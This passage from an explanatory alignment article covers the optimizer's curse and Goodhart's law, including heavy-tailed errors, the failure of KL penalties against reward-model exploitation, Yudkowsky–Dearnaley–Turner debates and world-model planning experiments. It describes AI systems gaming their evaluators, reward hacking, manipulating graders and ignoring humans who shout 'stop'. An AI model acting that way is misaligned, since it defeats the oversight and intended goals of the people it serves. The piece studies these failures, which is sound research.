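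- The error is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. In symbols, P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that for some k > 1, tᵏ · P(μ > t) / P(e > t) approaches 0.

The expected true value, E[μ | V ≥ t], then approaches E[μ], the average over all options, as t grows.

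The proof divides the possible true values into four regions. Very low values hardly matter, because they are rare and need an even larger error to reach the threshold t. Moderately high values also need a large error, and the two are unlikely to occur together. True values close to t or above it are much rarer than errors of that size. The remaining true values are ordinary ones, and all of them have nearly the same chance of reaching the threshold, because an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 99. The selected options therefore have nearly the same mix of true values as the whole set.

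The later paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also contains a converse. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. This holds however heavy the true value's tail is, so the spread of the options' true values never stops selection from working.

The 2024 paper mainly concerns a common safeguard for language models. Developers train these models to score well on a learned measure of quality, but penalize them for moving away from their original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to produce each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may fail to stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the errors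 have the Student-t tail above, and the model learns to produce an output with an error above a million once in 100,000 attempts. Its average score rises by 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Raising the average of a standard normal error by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.

### When more selection becomes counterproductive

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. In the paper's example of the strong version, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors have a power-law tail, meaning that the probability of a large error falls as a power of its size. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options first rises and then falls back to where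 it started. Among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true values.

From this case they derive a rule of thumb for when to stop. If estimates and true values have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share to select would be roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

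The rule does not hold in general. In the Student-t example above, the correlation is only 0.5, so the rule would forbid any selection, yet selection helps until only about 7% of the options remain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that if the true values have a power-law tail too, much stricter selection can still help. In one of their examples, selection helps until only about one option in four million remains.

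### Back to an unguided choice

"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. If the errors are independent of the true values, selecting for high estimates never does worse on average than picking at random, because better options are at least as likely to pass the threshold t. An option with a true value of μ passes if its error exceeds t − μ, which is at least as likely for a high μ as for a low one. Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic" for a complete loss of the benefit, which in the Student-t example returns the agent to an average of 0.

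How bad that is depends on the options. If they are all proposals from a competent team, a random one is probably acceptable, and the agent has only wasted the effort of searching. A random sequence of actions by a machine that controls a chemical plant could be dangerous, but that danger comes from the options and not from the selection.

### Errors that depend on the option

The main objection to these results, which Thomas and Kwa acknowledge, is that real errors are not independent of the options. They expect complicated or heavily optimized plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so that true values and errors both vary more. A reviewer of their post considered independence implausible because a proxy usually works in familiar situations and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies.

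Some evidence also suggests that errors are not independent of true values. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score the outputs of language models, and found that the scores mostly looked thin-tailed. If the errors were also thin-tailed and independent of true values, stronger optimization should keep improving the outputs. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score makes outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true values, though they allow that other reward models may have heavier tails.

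Dependence between true values and errors does not have to be harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the two are jointly normal and the true values vary more, the expected true value grows in proportion to the threshold, even if true values and errors are correlated. In a normal model, the expected true value follows the same straight line for extreme options as for ordinary ones, so a test on ordinary options would also reveal a reversal at the top.

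Other kinds of dependence can stop the benefit from growing even when they make the errors smaller. Kwa and colleagues describe true values with a standard deviation of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. With independent errors, the expected true value of the selected option grows without limit. They then set the error to zero for every option with a true value outside the range from −1 to 1. Extreme estimates now come almost entirely from options inside that range, because only those have errors. The paper states that the expected true value approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because options near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach an extreme estimate. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the benefit of selection stops growing in both cases.

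### What it takes to do harm

An agent does worse than choosing at random only if its errors favour bad options. This can happen if the options with large errors are bad on average, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, or if errors grow as options become more harmful.

Errors can cancel the benefit of searching more even when their tails are thin. Suppose that half of the options are worth 1 and the other half −1, and that the errors are normal with a mean of zero, so every estimate is unbiased. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the good options and 2 for the bad ones. A random choice is worth 0 on average. Options with estimates above 1 are worth 0.52 on average, so mild selection helps. But the average is −0.64 for estimates above 4 and almost −1 for those above 6. Bad options dominate at the top because they need an error of only three and a half standard deviations to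 reach 6, while good options need one of five.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are normal but their standard deviation depends on the true value, the expected true value of the selected options approaches whichever value has the noisiest estimates as selection gets stronger. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. In one simulation where strong selection backfired, the estimates still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

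El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which true values have no lower limit. The errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but their distribution has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors, even separately for good and bad options, would not reveal the problem.

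The size of the harm also depends on how bad the available options are. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which strict selection drives the true value to its minimum of 0. The average option is worth 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 compared with a random choice.

### Are extreme plans like this?

We should expect errors to favour harmful plans partly because an evaluator who overlooks a disaster overestimates the plan by a large amount. If a plan is worth −1,000 and the evaluator gives it a score of 5, the error is 1,005. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point about measures that have no extreme values themselves. When such a measure greatly overestimates an option, it is because the option's true value is extremely low.

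The overlooked disaster must also score higher than the alternatives, or selection will not favour it. Some plans score highly because of the same feature that makes them dangerous. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns premiums in every year without a crash, so it can look better than its competitors until it collapses. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by March in which winning under intense competition requires excessive risk-taking rather than merit. A plan can also score highly by manipulating its evaluator, which the reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post feared from very capable AI systems.

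Large effects alone do not make a plan's errors dangerous. If errors grow equally with benefit and harm, good options still have the advantage because they need a smaller error to reach the threshold. Harm becomes more likely if large changes are usually for the worse. That is plausible for a patient's body or a power grid, which work only within narrow limits, but less so for a company that is already failing.

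The premise is also open to doubt. Thomas and Kwa note that some very good plans are easier to evaluate than mediocre ones, as when a computer can check a formal proof. Many high-scoring mistakes are also merely useless. For example, a string of gibberish that a reward model scores highly will usually do no damage.

Evidence from reward models suggests that picking the highest-scoring answers can do worse than picking at random, but seldom does. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than the average answer. With two of the models, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct about 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. These tests measured only whether an answer was correct,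 so they cannot show whether large errors coincide with serious harm.

### An agent that knows the tails

An agent with an accurate model of its errors can avoid these losses. In the Student-t example, the posterior mean peaks at about 1.0 for an estimate near 3.3 and declines for higher estimates. With a thousand options or a million, the agent would pick one with an estimate close to 3.3 and get about 1.0, instead of the 0.35 or 0.03 it would get by picking the highest estimate. In the example with values of 1 and −1, it would pick an option with an estimate near 1.7 and get 0.59.

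An agent that picks the option with the highest posterior mean never does worse on average than a random choice, even when the errors favour bad options, because its posterior means average out to the mean of all true values. But knowing the tails of the error distribution does not restore the full benefit of searching. With normal errors, choosing from a million options would have yielded an average true value of 3.44. With Student-t errors, an agent gains almost nothing from looking at more options once it has one whose estimate is near the one that gives the highest posterior mean.

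*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on how statistical models behave when two sources of information disagree. Normal models produce a compromise that may fit neither source. Heavy-tailed models typically give one source more weight, and the other's influence partly or wholly disappears as the conflict grows.

The agent has to know which source to reject. Suppose the true values have the Student-t distribution and the errors are normal, the reverse of the example above. An estimate of 10 then implies a true value of about 9.6 instead of 0.4. The agent cannot find out which assumption is right by evaluating more options, as in the earlier example of two rival error models.

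Even a planner that can check true values may not sample enough extreme scores to detect a fault among them. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault affecting only the top fraction δ of scores can change the average result of picking the highest-scoring of N options by at most Nδ times the range of true values. A fault that affects one score in 100,000 is very unlikely to show up in a search of 100 options, but almost certain to show up in a search of a million. The decline in true value can also appear late. In their simulations with Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which are close to normal, the true value was still rising at 512 options, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

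Making estimates more accurate is safer than searching more widely. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if an agent selects a fixed share of its options, shrinking all its errors by the same factor never lowers the average true value of those it selects. This holds however the errors depend on the true values. In the example with values of 1 and −1, about one option in 265 has an estimate above 4, and these options are worth −0.64 on average. If the agent halves all its errors and selects the same share, the average rises to 0.84.

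## Would a more capable agent fix its errors unprompted?

A more capable agent has good reason to fix any error that makes it fail by its own standards. It has no such reason if the standards themselves are wrong, because it can meet them and still produce a bad result. The argument that capable AI will overcome the optimizer's curse is therefore strong for errors of estimation and much weaker for errors in the goal.

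### The argument from scientific competence

Roger Dearnaley makes the fullest case for self-correction. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023), he argues that an AI could hardly become an existential threat unless it could do scientific research, setting aside AIs that are superhuman only at manipulating people. A scientist has to weigh rival hypotheses, notice when a model no longer applies, and choose experiments that are worth their risk. An agent that kept choosing options it had overestimated would do all of this badly. He concludes that an AI that cannot handle the curse is too incompetent to be very dangerous.

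Dearnaley regards the remedy for the optimizer's curse as ordinary statistics and traces it to a 1961 paper by James and Stein. Particle physicists, he notes, routinely allow for the number of places they have searched before they announce a signal. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), he writes, "Problem solved." He adds that people are usually wary of plans they know little about, and he expects language models to be wary too because they learn from human text. He argues that anyone who finds a failure obvious should explain why an agent trying to learn human values would neither notice nor fix it.

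The argument is persuasive for factual errors. An AI that kept overpaying for oil fields would see the losses in its accounts and could revise its error model. But the argument assumes that the agent counts the error as an error, and an AI with a bad goal could be excellent at statistics without seeing the goal as a mistake. Dearnaley's own qualifications show that this assumption matters. His 2023 argument covers only value learners, AIs that try to find out what people want and act on it. For a capable AI with a fixed goal written by humans, he predicts "Doom". In the 2026 post, he says that the existential risk comes from AI that does not care about people, since even current models understand human values well. He also treats reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a training reward, as a separate problem that still affects language models.

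### The estimate, the target and what people value

Yudkowsky separates the two kinds of error in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia. He distinguishes three quantities:

- V is what people value.
- T is the formal target that designers give the AI, in the hope that it means V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

The gap between the AI's estimate and what people value then has two parts:

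U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning shrinks U − T, because the AI has reason to estimate its target accurately and gets better at doing so, but its own standards give it no reason to shrink T − V.

Suppose that an AI chooses from a million plans whose values to people, V, have a standard deviation of 1. The AI's target, T, differs from V by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates of T have errors of the same size. V, the difference between T and V, and the estimation errors are normal and independent. The AI knows exactly how its estimation errors are distributed and shrinks its estimates accordingly. It expects its chosen plan to score 5.6 on T, and on average the plan does, but the plan's average value to people is 2.8.

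Now suppose the AI learns to measure T exactly. It expects a score of 6.9 and gets it, while the plan is worth 3.4 to people. The AI's scores match its expectations on average both before and after this change, but the shortfall from people's point of view grows from 2.8 to 3.4.

People still benefit from the AI's learning in this example. The result is worse if the gap between T and V has the heavy Student-t tail described earlier, because an AI that measures T exactly would then pick a plan worth about 0.03 to people. An agent that wanted V and knew about the heavy tail would avoid such extreme plans, but an AI that wants T has no reason to, because their extreme T scores are accurate.

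Yudkowsky calls this problem Goodhart's curse. A powerful agent that optimizes a proxy for V will tend to find the places where the proxy most exceeds V. He imagines an AI that maximizes smiles because its designers hoped smiles would indicate happiness. Happy people do smile more than average, but the AI might produce about 10³⁰ times as many smiles by making tiny molecular smiley faces as it would by creating a world of happy people, so it would make the faces instead.

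An obvious remedy is to tell the AI that its goal is only an estimate of what people value. Yudkowsky agrees that designers should want this, but objects that they would have to define what it means to treat U as an estimate of V, and that any mistake in the definition becomes part of T.

Dearnaley has proposed that a value learner should also be uncertain about the definition itself, and consider rival hypotheses about what its designers meant and about when people are mistaken about their own values. This would let the AI correct many errors that a fixed definition would lock in, but the AI would still need a rule for what counts as evidence. If the rule treats contentment as evidence that a plan was good, the AI will count the contentment caused by a drug as evidence for giving everyone the drug, and more data will only make it more confident.

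### A target that leaves something out

The gap between T and V can arise without noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, each of which uses up resources, and the proxy omits at least one. An agent that maximizes the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

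In Neth's example, the features are happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. People value the sum of the two, but the proxy measures only happiness. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6. The agent can first use spare resources to raise happiness to about 3.6, which brings the total close to its maximum of 6.6. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2. Raising happiness by another quarter of a unit reduces beauty to 0, leaving a total of about 4.25.

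This agent makes no estimation errors, so a better understanding of the optimizer's curse would not change its behaviour.

The loss depends on how far the omitted features can fall. If the world starts with 2 units of each feature, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses this case to criticize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that proxy optimization eventually does harm. Their theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough. An AI that ignored the beauty of a car park would do little damage, unlike one that ignored the safety of a city's drinking water.

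### Selecting for flaws in the correction

Yudkowsky also argues that even when an agent has the right target, a wide search using a flawed prior or error model tends to select the plans whose value the flaw most overstates. This happened in the earlier example of a million plans, where a hidden 1% were noisy.

The simplest calculation in Dearnaley's *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* assumes that errors are normal and independent, and that the agent can estimate their size. He admits that these assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, and that a seriously flawed prior can produce fatter tails. His rule discounts each estimate by some multiple of its uncertainty. He still thinks rough estimates will do, because the discount grows very slowly with the number of options. But if a plan's errors are ten times as large as the agent believes, its discount will be ten times too small.

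A capable agent that cares about the result has good reason to look for its errors, but it may find them only by carrying out a bad plan.

Some designers hope that an AI uncertain about T will avoid disastrous plans, because it will reject plans whose value it is unsure of, and these will include the ones its designers forgot to consider. Yudkowsky replies that a search will find the exceptions, which are disastrous plans that the AI is confident about. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is disastrous but scores higher than any good plan, and that the AI's caution rules out 99.9% of these. If the AI considers ten plans, it has a one in 100,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one. With a million plans, the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is almost 100%.

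Greater capability could improve this safeguard or weaken it. As the AI learns, it will recognize more of the plans for which it had misjudged T, but it will also become less cautious where T itself is wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first, it knows little about brains and treats people's behaviour as evidence, so it heeds a warning not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain and finds that, under the definition, the best outcome is to give people heroin. It is now certain about T, so it learns nothing new when people shout "stop!"

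Making the AI permanently uncertain about its target would not help, because it would then learn nothing from people's objections. An AI cautious enough to rule out everything its designers might dislike might never act. Yudkowsky suspects that frustrated programmers would then turn off the caution for cases that seemed safe, and the AI's search would find the flaws in their idea of "safe".

Dearnaley thinks a competent value learner would realize that nobody meant it to hand out heroin. That is plausible if its target is what people meant. The remaining disagreement is over whether designers can give an AI that target, a problem that the statistical work of 1961 did not solve.

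### Flaws that nobody planted

Yudkowsky's argument applies even to an AI that doesn't want to deceive anyone. An evil genie would know what you really wanted and look for a way to ruin you while technically granting your wish. A neutral genie looks only for the highest score, but it may find the same loophole because scores are unusually high there.

Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, connects this to adversarial inputs, which score highly by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Researchers usually create them by adjusting an input step by step in whatever direction raises the score. Mind points out that picking the best of many candidates is a cruder version of the same search, comparable to evolution. He thinks the curse is most likely when inputs have many dimensions, since there are then many ways to adjust them.

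An opponent who understands the evaluator is still more dangerous than a random search. There are about 10¹⁵ possible plans with 50 yes-or-no steps. Suppose only one of them exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A random sample of a million plans has about a one in a billion chance of including it, but an opponent who knows the flaw can submit that plan directly. An opponent can also look for a new flaw whenever the agent fixes an old one, so the agent's past error rate is a poor guide to whether it will misjudge the next proposal.

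A neutral search that follows the scores can be almost as effective as an opponent at finding a flawed plan. Suppose every step a plan shares with the flawed plan raises its score a little. A search that tries all 50 single changes, keeps the best and repeats will reach the flawed plan in at most 50 rounds, or 2,500 evaluations. The flaw's rarity therefore protects an agent that samples plans at random, but not one that follows scores that rise toward the flaw.

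### Wanting the outcome or wanting the score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that some popular AI designs set one part of the system against another. One part proposes plans only to get high grades from the other, so it will look for plans that fool the grader. Turner expects this to happen even if the goal is as simple as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, so a better description of human values would not solve the problem. He also rejects the common hope that grading a plan is easier than inventing one, because this may be true of honest proposals but not of plans optimized to mislead the grader.

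He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The two boys act alike at first, but suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve him. The boy who wants high ratings starts spending time near the teacher. If that boy became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that some meaningless sequence of scribbles would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

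If the boy who cares about hard work learns that a plan looks good only because of a mistake in his own judgement, he has a reason to drop it. The other boy, who cares about the evaluation itself, has a reason to exploit the mistake. Intelligence helps with either response, so whether a more capable agent fixes its errors depends on which boy it resembles. Developers may find this hard to determine in advance, because the two boys behave alike while the evaluator is still cleverer than they are.

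Caring about the outcome is not enough either. Turner thinks an agent that rated every possible plan and took the top one would still pick a plan that exploited flaws in its own concepts. For example, an AI that wanted diamonds might choose to make objects that fit its concept of a diamond better than real diamonds do. People rarely search this way. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

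Turner also challenges the idea that any imperfection in an agent's values becomes disastrous under strong optimization. He cares about his brother, but surely not in a way that perfectly matches his brother's values. If the idea were right, a much more intelligent Turner would create a future his brother deeply regretted. Turner finds this plainly false. He can imagine being offered an "improvement" that would make him betray his brother, and he knows he would refuse it.

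In an imaginary dialogue Turner wrote to test this argument, Yudkowsky replies that evolution shaped people to care for their relatives. Turner answers that this explains where the caring came from, but not how it survives in a modern world so different from the one where it evolved. The mechanism, whatever it is, seems to work without a perfect copy of anyone's values.

The imaginary Yudkowsky also suggests that humans do not search hard enough to trigger the worst forms of the curse. Turner partly agrees. He says that if he rated an astronomical number of plans for improving himself, the highest-rated plan might be worse than doing nothing, but because he knows this, he would not choose a plan that way. His brother's safety therefore depends on Turner limiting his search as well as on his affection.

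One could also reply that two brothers are much more alike than a human and an AI. A speculative comment under the Arbital article suggests that an agent with a friend's values would be fairly safe, because friends have learned similar concepts and only weight them differently. If so, Turner's example is reassuring only to the extent that AI learns human concepts. Dearnaley is optimistic that it will, because language models learn from human writing and, in his view, have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about GPT-4. However, a model can answer such questions well without acting on the answers.

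Turner's evidence is also introspective, since he is predicting what a far more intelligent version of himself would choose. He later described his presentation of the argument as somewhat confused. The example is a good reason to doubt that every imperfection is fatal, but it doesn't show how often an AI's imperfections would be as harmless as a brother's.

### Dividing the weight between several goals

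Designers who are unsure which goal is right could give an AI several candidates, each with a probability, and have it maximize the weighted average. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski doubts that this removes the problem. If each candidate is only roughly right, so is their average. The average may withstand more optimization than any single candidate, but he sees no reason to think it would never fail.

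Even if the true goal is on the list, the AI may sacrifice it. Suppose each plan is scored from 0 to 1 on every goal, and the true goal has a weight of 0.4. One plan scores 0.9 on the true goal and 0.3 on all the others, for a weighted average of 0.54. Another scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.6, so the AI picks it. Only a weight above one half guarantees that a plan fully satisfying the true goal will beat one that scores 0 on it.

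Demski thinks the worst case is unlikely, because the candidates all get their weight from fitting what the AI has seen of human behaviour and so should agree about a lot. He is not sure they would agree enough. In the discussion under his post, he considers an AI that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It could make an object that counts as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the AI does better to gamble on one goal and ignore the other.

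Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that this reasoning treats value as roughly proportional to resources. If depriving the true goal of something essential destroys a great deal of value, abandoning that goal will lose more value than the other goals gain. The table illustrates his point for an AI that divides its resources between the true goal and one rival, with each goal's value depending on its share in the same way.

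| Value of a share r | Share for the true goal if its weight is 10% | Share if its weight is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to r | 0% | 0% |
| Square root of r | 1.2% | 31% |
| Logarithm of r | 10% | 40% |

With the logarithm, value falls without limit as a goal's share approaches zero, so the AI never abandons either goal, and each gets a share equal to its weight. The square root gives a goal with a low weight much less protection. Armstrong's reply therefore works only if value falls steeply enough and the AI knows this. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources.

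Later that year, Armstrong (2019) argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* that sacrificing a goal is not always a mistake. He describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to its goal being to stand on the left and 49.9% to its goal being to stand on the right, so it goes left and stays there forever. Somebody who wanted it on the right would still have agreed to this policy before learning which goal was more probable, because moving back and forth wastes time. But if the value of each additional turn on a square declines, even very slowly, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares.

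Compromises also become more attractive if one action can serve several goals. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 to the left-hand goal and 0.5 to the right-hand one. Its weighted value is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses it and both goals benefit. But if a square is worth 1.5 to the left-hand goal and −0.1 to the right-hand one, its weighted value is 0.70, and the robot chooses it even though it harms the right-hand goal.

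A list of goals can also produce a version of the curse. Among many candidate goals, some will be much easier to satisfy than others, and Armstrong compares the AI's preference for the easier ones to the winner's curse. A goal with a weight of 1% that can reach a score of 1,000 adds up to 10 to the weighted average, while a true goal that can never exceed 1 adds less than 1. Putting all the goals on a common scale removes this advantage.

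Armstrong thinks it is harder to ensure that the true goal is on the list and has a fair weight. Learning methods usually favour simple hypotheses, and human values are complicated. Even in the logarithmic case, a goal with a weight of one in a million would receive only a millionth of the resources, and a missing goal would receive none.

All of this assumes that the AI cannot learn more about which goal is right. Shah commented that if it can, doing so is almost always better than committing to the weighted average first, and Armstrong agreed. For the robot with two squares, learning the answer would raise its expected reward from 0.501 to 1 per turn, so it would have a strong reason to ask without being told to. A robot already certain that the wrong square was the right one would have no such reason.

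## What happens when AI planners search harder?

In experiments, searching harder helps a planner whose model predicts well, but with a poor model it mostly finds plans that the model overrates. The most detailed evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who tested simulated robots in four environments and determined whether the search or the model caused each failed plan to fail.

### How the planner picks its actions

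The robot receives a picture of a goal, such as a block in a certain position, and has to find a sequence of movements that leads to it. For each candidate sequence, a world model predicts a compressed numerical description of the final image, rather than its pixels. The planner scores the sequence essentially by the squared distance between this prediction and the description of the goal picture, so a smaller distance means a higher estimated value.

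There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the planner uses the cross-entropy method. In PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface, the planner starts with 300 random sequences. It keeps the ten that score best, fits a probability distribution to them, draws 300 new sequences from that distribution, and repeats. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences, and the robot carries out the average of the final distribution.

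The researchers can also run any sequence in the simulator and apply the same cost formula to the scene that actually results. Each sequence therefore has a predicted cost and a real cost, and the disappointment is the real cost minus the predicted cost.

### Search failures and scoring failures

Jia and colleagues distinguish two ways for a plan to fail. In a search failure, the planner never tried a good sequence that its model would have ranked first. In a scoring failure, the model ranked a bad sequence ahead of a good one.

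To tell search failures from scoring failures, the researchers needed a sequence of movements that they knew would work. They took short extracts from recorded demonstrations and used the final scene of each extract as the goal, so the demonstrated movements were certain to reach it. If the demonstrated sequence has a better predicted score than every sequence the planner tried, the failure is a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure.

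With a world model called DINO-WM, the planner failed 20 of 64 PushT tasks. In 17 of these failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 sequences the researchers recorded from the search. When they ran the sequences in the simulator, at least one worked in only three of the failed tasks. Better scoring of those sequences could therefore have rescued at most three tasks.

The planner had scored another 8,100 sequences that nobody recorded, and one of those might have had a better score than the known solution. A second test on 96 tasks compared the known solution with all 9,000 sequences. Search failures made up 29 of the 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of the 28 with a second model, JEPA-WM.

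Better candidates helped, as the diagnosis implies. With 100 demonstration extracts from similar situations added to its final candidates, the planner solved 78 of the 96 tasks using DINO-WM, up from 62, and 82 using JEPA-WM, up from 68. It still solved every task it had solved before.

### Plans that the model overrates

Metaworld, in which a robot arm opens doors and presses buttons, gave the opposite result. To succeed, the planner had to bring both the object and the robot's hand to within 5 cm of their goals. With DINO-WM it succeeded in 45 of 112 tasks, and all 67 failures were scoring failures. All 85 failures with JEPA-WM were also scoring failures.

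The cost formula was sound. Jia and colleagues tested it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success has a lower cost than a randomly picked failure. A perfect cost scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 for real costs but only 0.54 for predicted costs. In one task, the model predicted that the planner's choice would open a door and have a cost of 0.79. The door stayed half open, and the real cost was 1.67. The known solution, which does open the door, had a predicted cost of 1.00.

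Among pairs of plans for the same task where one succeeded and the other failed, the successful plan had the lower predicted cost only 25% of the time. The planner causes much of this, because it supplies the plans with the lowest predicted costs, and many of those fail. The table compares four ways of picking a plan with DINO-WM for the same 112 tasks.

| Plan | Median disappointment | Tasks solved |
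|---|---|---|
| Known solution | −0.58 | 112 |
| Most similar demonstration, without using the model | −0.23 | 72 |
| Lowest predicted cost among 100 demonstrations | −0.14 | 78 |
| Lowest predicted cost among the planner's final 300 candidates | +0.29 | 44 |

The model's estimates are biased even before any selection, because it underrates demonstrations. Picking the demonstration it rates best out of 100 narrows the gap between the actual and predicted results. The planner's own search reverses the gap, so the chosen plan does worse than predicted. Selection is only part of the reason for this reversal, since the planner's candidates also lie farther from the model's training data.

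A further test used a simulated kitchen called RoboCasa and two world models trained on recordings of real robots. On the 90 main tasks, the planner succeeded 75 times with one model and 80 with the other, while an arm that stayed still succeeded 69 times. All 25 of the planner's failures were scoring failures. On a separate set of 49 development tasks, the planner solved 18, fewer than the 31 solved by an arm that stayed still. Many of the goals were only a few centimetres from the starting position, and the planner often moved the arm away from them.

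### A search four times as large

Jia and colleagues then had the planner sample 1,200 sequences per round instead of 300. They predicted beforehand that any drop in predicted cost would tend to come with a drop in real cost on PushT but not on Metaworld.

| Environment and model | Correlation between changes in predicted and real cost | Solved with the normal search | Solved with the larger search |
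|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks with each model. The real cost fell in only 48 tasks with DINO-WM and 53 with JEPA-WM. The rise from 27 to 34 successes could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the two environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

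The extra search on Metaworld was therefore mostly wasted, but it did little damage. However, a fourfold increase is a weak test of whether more search does harm. Going from 4,500 sequences to 18,000 raises the earlier bound on expected regret by only 8%.

Searching less did not help either. On 28 development tasks, the researchers cut the search to 450 sequences, a tenth of its normal size. With DINO-WM, the planner then solved nine tasks instead of 13. Every failure was still a scoring failure, in which even this small search found a sequence that the model rated above the known solution.

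A larger search also changes where the planner looks, so the researchers ran another test in which only the number of options varied. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they collected 30 demonstration extracts, ran all of them, and had the model pick from random subsets. With DINO-WM, the pick succeeded in 45% of tasks when there was one extract to choose from, 54% with five and 50% with all 30. At least one of the 30 extracts worked in 95% of tasks.

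These averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Going from one extract to 30 raised the success rate from 47% to 63% in the third of tasks where the model ranked the extracts most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% in the third where the ranking was least accurate.

### Averaging instead of choosing

If the world model cannot pick the right demonstration, the robot may do better without it. When Jia and colleagues had the robot carry out the average of the same 30 extracts, with no world model, it solved 127 of the 168 tasks. When it carried out the extract the model picked, it solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM.

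A simple calculation shows why averaging demonstrations can work better than having a model pick one. Suppose each demonstration differs from a working sequence by a shared offset b plus an individual deviation with standard deviation s, and the true loss is the square of the total difference. A demonstration picked at random then has an expected loss of b² + s². The average of K demonstrations has an expected loss of b² + s²/K, because the individual deviations partly cancel. With b = 1, s = 3 and K = 30, the expected loss is 10 for a random demonstration and 1.3 for the average. An accurate model could do better still by finding a demonstration whose deviation cancels the offset. But if the model's prediction errors are much larger than the differences between demonstrations, its pick is hardly better than a random one.

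The 127 successes depended heavily on extra information, because the researchers selected demonstrations whose movements matched both the hand's starting position and its goal position. When the demonstrations matched only the starting position, averaging solved 13 tasks. Still, the model chose from the same 30 extracts, so it had the same advantage. With DINO-WM, averaging beat the model's choice by 138 tasks to 108 even when success depended only on the object's position.

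Averaging demonstrations fails where the path has to be precise. In an environment called Wall, an agent must pass through the only door in a wall. The demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their average rarely reaches it. The average solved only three of 64 tasks, while a planner that started its search from the demonstrations solved 59.

### Making the model worse, and better

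PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the contrast between them might have nothing to do with the accuracy of the world model. To check this, Jia and colleagues kept PushT unchanged and damaged only the model, rounding the numbers inside it more and more coarsely. The table gives results for 96 new tasks, except the second column, which comes from 32 development tasks.

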